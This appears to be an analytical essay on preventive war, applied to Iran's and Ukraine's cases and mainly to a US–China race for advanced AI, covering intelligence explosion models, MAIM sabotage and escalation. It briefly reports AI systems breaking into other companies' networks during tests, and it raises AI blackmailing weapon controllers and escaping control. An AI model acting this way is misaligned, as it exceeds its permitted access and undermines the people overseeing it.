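In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled data on all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that this was more likely if the two countries had fought before, the country with the programme was highly authoritarian, or their foreign policies conflicted. Fox and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for earlier violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not confirm the explanation.

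Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking, but individual cases suggest otherwise. Fuhrmann writes that the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared condemnation. The two findings may be compatible, because a government that planned a raid and then cancelled it still counts in the data as one that seriously considered attacking.

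The data are much better than a list of attacks would be because they include abandoned plans. But a government that rejected an attack after one meeting may have left no record, and many archives are still closed. These missing cases probably inflate the apparent share of considered attacks that leaders carried out. The data also leave out the kind of restraint that Chadefaux described, even though the threat of force worked best in those cases.

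The balance of power before the shift may matter too. In Powell's condition, the threshold for war is the same however strong the declining side is at the start. Schub (2017) argues in *Unfair fights* that a smaller shift can cause war when one side is much stronger, because that side loses less in beating a weak opponent and the result is more certain.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched, war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, and D is 0.9. Under Powell's condition, B attacks only if A's chance of winning will rise from 50 to more than 83 per cent. Now suppose A's chance is only 5 per cent and war would destroy 5 per cent of the prize. B attacks if A's chance will rise above about 11 per cent.

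In an earlier version of the study, Schub tested this idea on 113 cases involving rivals with nuclear programmes. The estimated probability of preventive conflict was 16 per cent for a fairly even pair, such as Egypt and Iraq, and about 37 per cent for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq. He warns that the cases aren't random, since an imbalance of power may affect whether a state starts a nuclear programme. His argument fits Israel's raids better than it fits American restraint towards China, which was far weaker than the United States in 1964.

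### Iran since June 2025

Iran spread its nuclear programme over several sites, some of them deep underground. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, thought an attack was less likely than the media suggested, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. They also doubted that an attack would do much good, since Iran could rebuild quickly and might have secret facilities.

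Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in nine days later. The forecast was wrong, but the events fit the theory behind it better, because Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024. The Israeli and American governments feared that Iran would use its highly enriched uranium to make weapons. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the stock at 441 kg, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

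Diplomacy was an alternative, and it had worked for a time. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying, and Iran later far exceeded the limits. American and Iranian officials were negotiating again when Israel attacked.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran. But Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into the bombed sites since then, and it hasn't said what happened to the uranium. The strikes have almost certainly delayed Iran's programme, but outsiders now have much less evidence of how long the delay will last.

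The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during negotiations as in the first attack, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials gave several reasons, including regime change and the nuclear programme, so the second attack is only weak evidence that the first had failed. Some officials called the second attack preemptive, but Senator Mark Warner, whom the administration had briefed, said there was no evidence that Iran had been about to strike the United States.

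Two attacks during negotiations must have made it harder for Iran to trust American promises. In June 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran would have struggled to reverse its part of the deal because its enrichment plants were in ruins, while an American president could have restored the sanctions quickly. The ceasefire collapsed in July, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

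International Business Times reported that by mid-November President Trump was saying no nuclear deal was needed, and Iranian officials were refusing to send the uranium abroad. According to Murphy, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reports that at the end of the month Iran was still rejecting inspections of the bombed sites and wanted the IAEA to condemn the attacks.

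### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 may also have been preventive. *Putin's Preventive War* argues that Ukraine joining NATO would have permanently shifted the balance of power against Russia. Western countries were training and arming Ukraine's forces, so President Putin probably thought he had little time left to act before the likely losses became too great.

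Smith (2024), in *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, applies the commitment problem to both sides' decisions before the war. Ukraine's difficulty was presumably similar to Finland's in 1939. The Minsk agreements aimed to end the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, and D'Anieri (2023) likewise blames their failure on the parties' inability to commit to their promises. But Smith rejects the common argument that NATO provoked the invasion and thinks the logic of commitment problems exposes flaws in it.

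*Putin's Preventive War* assumes the theory is valid and uses it to interpret incomplete facts. This method can show that the invasion is consistent with a preventive motive, but not that this motive was decisive. The article acknowledges that historians will also debate the role of Putin's nationalist or imperialist beliefs.

Putin has an obvious interest in presenting the invasion of Ukraine as defensive. When he announced it, he recalled how the Soviet Union had tried to avoid provoking Germany before Germany attacked in 1941, and said that Russia would not repeat the mistake. Yet Ukraine was not close to joining NATO, and seven months earlier Putin had published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. In September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian provinces, which would have been unnecessary if it had only wanted to keep Ukraine out of NATO.

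If Putin mainly wanted to keep NATO away from Russia, the invasion of Ukraine backfired, because Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Finland's entry more than doubled the length of Russia's land border with the alliance, and Russia did not invade Finland. This counts against the idea that fear of NATO was enough to cause the war, though Putin may have cared much more about Ukraine than about Finland. He could also have both feared Ukraine's growing strength and wanted its territory.

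## How large and fast a shift advanced AI could bring

In 1914 Moltke thought Germany had two or three years before Russia became too strong, and in 1941 Japanese planners could compare their navy with the American one ship by ship. A government that fears a rival's AI has much less information. It would need to estimate how much the AI would improve the rival's chance of winning a war, how soon, and for how long. It might also not see the change coming. Researchers disagree about all of this, largely because they disagree about what will happen once AI systems do most AI research.

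### When AI research speeds itself up

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine much cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Researchers now call the process behind it recursive self-improvement.

Such a feedback loop can speed up or fade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) sets out a common model in which the outcome depends on which of two effects is stronger. More efficient AI raises research output, as adding researchers would, but less than proportionally because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Meanwhile, the easiest discoveries come first, so each further gain takes more research than the last.

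If the number of chips stays fixed, the AI's efficiency E grows at a rate of kEʳ, where k is a constant and r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra AI labour adds to research output, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of E takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and each doubling raises research output by 60 per cent. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling makes the next one:

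| Extra research needed for each new doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 months | 10.5 months | 9.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 60% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 12 months | 13.5 months | 15.2 months | 35 months |

Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely many doublings within eight years. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because each trip round the loop takes time. Improving a chip factory may take decades, and training a new model takes months. Unless those times shrink towards zero, AI can go round the loop only a finite number of times before any given date. He thinks progress might accelerate while AI shortens the research cycle, continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then level off near some limit.

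Power can shift without infinite growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A country six months behind would then be missing what used to be five years of progress.

He also shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion by measuring progress over a limited period, since the next gains may be harder or easier than the last. So even if A showed B all its research records, they might still disagree about A's future progress.

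### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three versions of the loop. In a software explosion, AI systems improve algorithms and training methods while running on existing chips. An AI-technology explosion adds better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion also includes the factories that make the chips. They argue that the broader loops would start more gradually but could still become very fast, even if software progress had stalled.

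The type of explosion matters for war because it affects who gains. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default, whereas a full-stack explosion would involve many countries and industries. A full-stack explosion would also require construction that satellites could see, while a software explosion might show very little from outside. In *AI and International Security*, written for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn that rivals may find it essentially impossible to observe advances made inside a small data centre. A software explosion would therefore give B the least warning, and it is also the type most likely to leave B far behind.

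### Objections to an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions with too little support. Good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. Research can also go only as fast as its slowest essential step, and physical limits eventually stop any growth. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady improvements in performance in chess and other areas.

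Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that AI research effort could grow fast enough to make up for it. They base this on evidence about how past research has improved algorithms. They also find possible ways around two bottlenecks, the months needed to train a system from scratch and the cost of experiments.

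The chess argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on the usual rating scale, which Ord notes is logarithmic. Chess programs have improved steadily on that scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

The bottleneck objection seems the most serious. If AI did 80 per cent of research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only five times as fast. That would be well short of an explosion, but a country that sustained that pace for several years could still gain a large lead.

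Some forecasts of very fast change don't depend on an endless loop of AI improving AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while total AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. They argue that once the two are comparable in size, AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. At that pace, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima about three months after the Manhattan Project began.

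They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. This matters for the military balance because new ways to break into computer networks might arrive long before new ways to find submarines.

### How much AI research AI systems do now

OpenAI said that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (Fortune, 2026). It also said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher that could choose its own questions and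 run experiments with less supervision. Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans* notes that people still set research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

The 3.1 figure measures effort rather than progress. If ten agents repeated the same failed experiment, all of their work would presumably count. OpenAI also used its own metrics to judge whether it had met its goal.

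Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained another model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. But in its assessment of a later model, Claude Opus 5, the company concluded that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. That assessment predates Anthropic's newest models.

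The feedback loop has therefore started, though people are still part of it. B would most want to know whether each gain is making the next one come sooner, and these documents don't establish that.

### Whether a lead in AI would win a war

Better AI shifts power only if it improves a country's chance of winning. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND, Fearon doubts that it would do so against a nuclear-armed state, because such a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up.

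Fearon argues that AGI could undo this only by making possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. To disarm the other side, an attacker would need to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them all under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack that disabled the enemy's command systems would work only for a while, unless an invasion or physical strike followed.

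The defender could make this harder by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or even moving submarines into large lakes. A missile shield would face similar problems because some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities instead.

If both routes fail, even enormous economic growth would not let A conquer B. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may therefore win even if its army is weaker. He also expects delays between an AI system's ideas and working weapons, because people still have to build factories, change organisations and train troops.

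Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object more generally that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Their objection is a good reason not to be too confident in any list of countermeasures, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence would overcome them.

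A stronger argument for a decisive strategic advantage is that B might be unable to build countermeasures soon enough, even if they were possible in principle. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level once expected by the time that submarine retired. But A would also need time to build and install the new sensors, and decoys may be quicker to make than a network that can search an ocean.

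Fearon's argument seems convincing for AI that is about as capable as people, or somewhat more capable. It is less convincing for superintelligence with a lead of several years. Rendall and colleagues report that some writers think espionage would soon erase any lead. But a brief advantage would be enough if A could use it to disarm B.

AI that was exceptionally good at cyberattacks could greatly help one side's conventional forces, at least for a short time. But if both sides had it, neither could be sure that its own weapons would work, and Fearon thinks this might make each slightly more reluctant to attack.

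### A fast and a slow shift

Pruet and colleagues argue that a country behind in AI has little reason to attack if the benefits arrive gradually, but much more reason if AI quickly gives its rival a decisive advantage. The formal condition for war lets us compare the speed of such a shift with the destructiveness of war.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched today and each values next year's prize at 95 per cent of this year's. Suppose also that A will leave B everything A could not take by force, as in the version of the model most favourable to peace. The table shows how destructive a war today would have to be to deter B from attacking.

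| What AI does for A | The change takes one year | The change comes evenly over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning rises to 95%, and war stays equally destructive | 29% of the prize | 7% of the prize |
| A becomes certain to win, and war would no longer destroy anything | 90% of the prize | 20% of the prize |

In the first row, if war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, B attacks when the shift is fast but not when it is slow. If war would destroy 40 per cent, B doesn't attack in either case. Doubling the destructiveness of war therefore prevents this attack, as does spreading the shift over ten years.

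The second row represents a decisive strategic advantage. If it arrives next year, A can then take everything at no cost, so the most B can get from peace is this year's prize, worth 1. The full stream of prizes is worth 20, so an even chance of winning it is worth 10, before subtracting what the war destroys. B prefers war unless the war would destroy at least 90 per cent of the prize.

The earlier result that no shift in power can cause a war that would destroy half the prize or more assumes that a war after the shift would be as destructive as one before it. The result may not hold if B expects to lose its nuclear deterrent, because B may then prefer a terrible war now to being at A's mercy later. The 90 per cent figure also assumes that B has an even chance of winning today. If B's chance were only 10 per cent, the destruction of half the prize would be enough to deter it from war.

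B is unlikely to be certain that A will gain such an advantage. Suppose B thinks A has a one-in-five chance of gaining it next year, and that the two will otherwise remain evenly matched. B would then be deterred from attacking if war would destroy just 8 per cent of the prize. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to AGI. In this example, evidence that A could soon find B's submarines might make B much more likely to attack, even if A's AI research were going no faster than B had expected.

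## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

A state that fears a rival's AI has options short of war. It could bribe an engineer or corrupt a training run, and the rival might never learn why its new system performed badly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China can already sabotage each other's AI projects in these ways, and that neither will let the other become the only state with superintelligence. It calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

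### From spying to missile strikes

Suppose state A is close to building superintelligence. If A keeps control of the system, it may be able to dictate terms to its rival, state B. If A loses control, the system may threaten B as well. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that B would sabotage the project either way, and that A, knowing this, has little reason to race. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and describe it as the default because it needs no treaty, only governments that recognise how vulnerable their projects are to sabotage.

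B's fear that A will lose control of its AI system isn't a commitment problem. A credible promise from A would remove B's fear of A's future demands, but not this fear, because even a sincere government can't guarantee the behaviour of a system it doesn't control. B would need evidence that A could control the system, or some say over how A built it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to escalate in steps. B starts by spying on A's developers. Next, insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data or the model itself, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that isn't enough, B openly attacks the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is missile strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

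To maintain this arrangement, they want governments to tell each other what the steps are, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors check which projects are dangerous and which are ordinary commercial services. The inspectors could be AI systems that report only whether a site is complying, to protect its secrets. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They intend MAIM to give governments time to develop better verification, not to last for decades.

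The comparison with the Cold War is misleading in one important way, because under MAIM each government threatens to attack first, in response to something the other is building at home. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, so a government that attacks nobody should be safe. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts the logic that kept the peace. A closer precedent is probably Israel's policy of attacking its rivals' nuclear reactors, which didn't stop Iraq or Syria from starting to build one.

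### Knowing when to attack

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack prevents a state from arming only if its rival can see it arming. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that intelligence on a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates a tolerable project from an intolerable one. They expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and to misread what it sees.

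A could exploit the lack of a threshold. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step would provoke an attack. He considers automated AI research the most natural red line, but a fuzzy one. By OpenAI's count, AI agents already do more work than people in its research organisation, so a state drawing this line would have to specify how much automation is too much.

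Delaney also replies that vague threats can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. B could also show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage. This is a reasonable answer if A's progress is slow. If A could go from a tolerable system to a decisive one in a few months, B might not have time to send a warning and wait for a response.

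Mistakes are also likely in a crisis. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes an incident, reported by CNN, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. The incident did not involve a race for AGI, but evidence about a rival's AI research would be harder to check than a ship's cargo.

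Covert sabotage adds another source of error. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that training runs often fail by themselves, because this gives saboteurs cover. But if A thinks the sabotage was bad luck, it won't be deterred from trying again. And if A's training run fails through bad luck, A may blame B. Biddle also notes that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. If one of them broke into a foreign laboratory, the laboratory's government could easily mistake the accident for an attack.

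### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defending a large AI project is impractical. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. The RAND critics think attackers have the harder task, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

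These claims are compatible, because destroying a country's AI industry is much harder than delaying its most advanced project. Delaney notes that computing power is currently very centralised, which makes it fairly easy to sabotage. A few well-chosen attacks might therefore delay the leading state by some months, although they would leave its researchers and methods intact.

Recent wars have shown how exposed data centres are to attack. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and Ukraine struck data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex in October. But both attackers were already at war, so these attacks are not evidence that a country would start a war to stop a rival's AI. They also don't show how long such an attack would delay a project that could move its work to other sites.

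Escalation is the most serious risk, and it depends on how much B expects to lose by doing nothing. Suppose a cyberattack has a 30 per cent chance of stopping A for long enough to matter and a 1 per cent chance of starting a war. A missile strike has a 70 per cent chance of stopping A but a 40 per cent chance of starting a war. B would lose 90 in the war, on a scale where the whole stake is worth 100. The table shows B's expected gain from each attack, compared with doing nothing.

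| What B loses if A succeeds | Gain from a cyberattack | Gain from a missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 | −1 |
| 70 | 20.1 | 13 |
| 90 | 26.1 | 27 |

If B has time for only one attack, it chooses missiles only when it expects to lose nearly everything. If it has time for both, it does better to start with the cyberattack. If the cyberattack fails and the other odds stay the same, a missile strike is still worth 13 when B expects to lose 70, so B would fire missiles even though it would not have chosen them as its only attack.

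The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern seems likely to hold more widely. Cheap sabotage makes missile strikes less likely as long as the sabotage works. A faster AI project makes strikes more likely, because B has less time to try anything else. Mazarr adds that a country may be able to block a rival's attack if it reaches superintelligence before the attack begins. If B believes this, it has a reason to act early, when its evidence is weakest.

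### Estimates of the risk

Burdette and Demelash's RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios for preventive military action. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

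The size of the shift in power can't explain this difference. Suppose the only country with AGI would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and the odds are even when both countries have it or neither does. With a discount factor of 0.95, Powell's condition implies that a country about to lose its monopoly attacks if war would destroy less than 27 per cent of the prize. For a country about to face a rival's monopoly, the threshold is 26 per cent.

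The two countries would differ more in what they know and what they risk. A country that already has AGI has seen what it can do, and might use it to attack with fewer losses or a better chance of success. A country without AGI would have to attack a strong rival based on a forecast of what AGI could do. These differences make Burdette and Demelash's ranking plausible. However, a country with a large lead might feel too secure to attack, as Levy observed of states with an enormous military advantage. It might also be able to slow its rival by other means.

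In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) takes the paper to mean that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He thinks this puts AI policy experts in a difficult position, because officials can't prepare for AGI unless someone explains how much it might change the world, but the explanation could give them a reason to attack. His reading also implies that an estimate of the risk that is low today may rise if leaders' beliefs change.

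Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates probabilities for steps in the argument for MAIM. He assumes that the United States is ahead in AI. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

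Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM would work roughly as its supporters describe. The same numbers give a 42 per cent chance of effective sabotage, and a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. That last outcome is probably the most dangerous, so the 17 per cent matters more than the 25 for judging the risk of war.

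Delaney's figures look much higher than Burdette and Demelash's "low", but he counts cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, whereas they are concerned with military action. He describes his numbers as personal credences and gives several reasons why China might hold back. It might fear American retaliation, or expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American systems. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so the government might not see the danger in time.

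Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a preventive war is likely. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

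A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to bomb a rival's data centre, but it also has little reason to make sure its own systems stay under control. If a dramatic demonstration then changed its mind, it might have only a short time to decide what to do about the rival.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Two contributors to the Perry World House and RAND collection disagree about whether a faster AI race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments don't know what their rivals can do or intend to do. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period, and that AGI might later help governments predict one another better. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He says competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the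 consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Debs and Monteiro's work supports Kreps's claim that ambiguity is dangerous. But a fast race need not be open, and racing governments have strong reasons to keep their methods secret. A fast race also shifts power in less time, which makes preventive war more attractive. If the race would be secret at either speed, Brundage's position seems stronger. Kreps's proposal would be more convincing if she showed how speed would produce openness.

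### Making an attack less attractive

In the same collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways a state could avert an attack on its AGI development. It can protect its facilities so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for example by being more transparent or sharing technology.

Each approach changes a different number in the example above, where B gains 27 from a missile strike if it expects to lose 90 from A's success. To reduce that gain to zero, better protection would have to lower the strike's chance of success from 70 to 40 per cent, threats would have to raise the chance of war from 40 to 70 per cent, or reassurance would have to convince B that it would lose only about 51 if A succeeded.

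Threats seem the least attractive of these. They work by making war more likely if B attacks anyway, and Mueller points out that it is hard to credibly threaten retaliation for limited or deniable attacks. The source of a cyberattack or the assassination of a researcher may not be obvious, whereas the source of a large missile strike is. Reassurance has fewer drawbacks if it works, but B would have to believe that A would still keep its promises after gaining the advantage.

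Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, relies mostly on protection and reassurance. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather better intelligence on AI, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Most importantly, they would protect their infrastructure and societies well enough to withstand an attack and retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise argue that the United States should concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI without disaster. Their plan would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, but it is not designed to win the race or slow it down.

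These plans contradict MAIM on whether AI projects should be easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want the projects to stay vulnerable because this discourages a bid for sole control, whereas Mazarr wants to harden, disperse and conceal them. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch each project and sabotage it without missiles.

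The disagreement is largely about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces a sudden and complete defeat. If he is right, B can tolerate A protecting its data centres. But if A could gain a decisive strategic advantage within a year, B would have no way to stop A's project once it was protected, and so would have a strong reason to attack before the protection was in place.

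Backup power and spare equipment would also be safer forms of protection than secret sites. They make an attack less useful without hiding much, while secret sites hide evidence that might have reassured B. Mazarr's list includes both kinds of protection, although concealment seems to work against his other aim of giving each country a clearer view of the other's progress.

### What governments and their advisers are doing

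Mazarr reports that neither government seems to be thinking in MAIM's terms yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. This is encouraging, but public statements are weak evidence of what a government has planned for an emergency.

In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told a US Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return (The Washington Times, 2025). Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks that AGI's military benefits are uncertain and easy to overstate, and that getting it first would bring a smaller advantage than people expect. Both could be right, because Weisiger was assessing what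 is likely and Mitre said only that such a weapon was possible. A cautious official might still plan for it.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea of attacking Chinese data centres to a wider audience. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He examines the choices governments would face in four phases, from a race in which neither the United States nor China has AGI to a world in which both do. His nine recommendations include a planning exercise on when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

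Wilkins (2026) put military strikes in the headline of *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and China.com's *“Reckless in the Extreme”* (2026) told Chinese readers that an American think tank had proposed them. Stokes does include preventive strikes among the measures Washington should consider, but he calls them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, as the French site Developpez.com reported. He also writes that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, and he recommends talks with China about AI.

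Planning an attack can be sensible even for a government that hopes never to carry it out. An exercise might convince officials that they could never have good enough evidence, or that the strikes would fail. But other governments can see proposals for such planning. A Chinese official who read only the headlines might conclude that China should hide its most advanced work. That would make American intelligence worse and increase the danger of the situation Stokes wants to prepare for.

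According to Stokes, the two governments' leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The channel could help with false alarms, such as a failed training run that looks like sabotage, but it would help less with a real shift in power.

So far the United States has acted mainly by restricting chip exports. These controls are at least partly preventive, since they are meant to keep China from gaining capabilities it could use later, but they are not an attack. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American approach partly to the belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), reports that the latest control, in force since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in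 data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres in other countries.

For the United States, chip controls are much safer than missiles and probably reduce any temptation to use missiles. If China's AI progresses more slowly, Washington has less reason to fear being overtaken. But the controls could give China more reason to sabotage American projects. Delaney notes that a chip shortage might prevent China from keeping up even if it stole the best American models, which would make a lasting American lead more likely.

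American controls on chip exports to China resemble the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, but the comparison is imperfect. Japan could seize more oil by force. China makes some of its own chips and can still improve its algorithms, and it could not capture the industry that makes American-designed chips by seizing a single site. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons. The controls are therefore unlikely to provoke a war by themselves, though they may make sabotage seem more justified.

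These pressures could do the most damage in a dispute over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that once China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centres would seem much less extraordinary. A government might therefore attack its rival's AI programme during a war even if it would never start a war over AI.

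## Bargains between people and AI systems

A government that bombs a rival's data centre usually fears what the rival will do with the AI inside it. But if AI systems come to have aims of their own, they could themselves be a party to the conflict, and people everywhere could be the side losing power.

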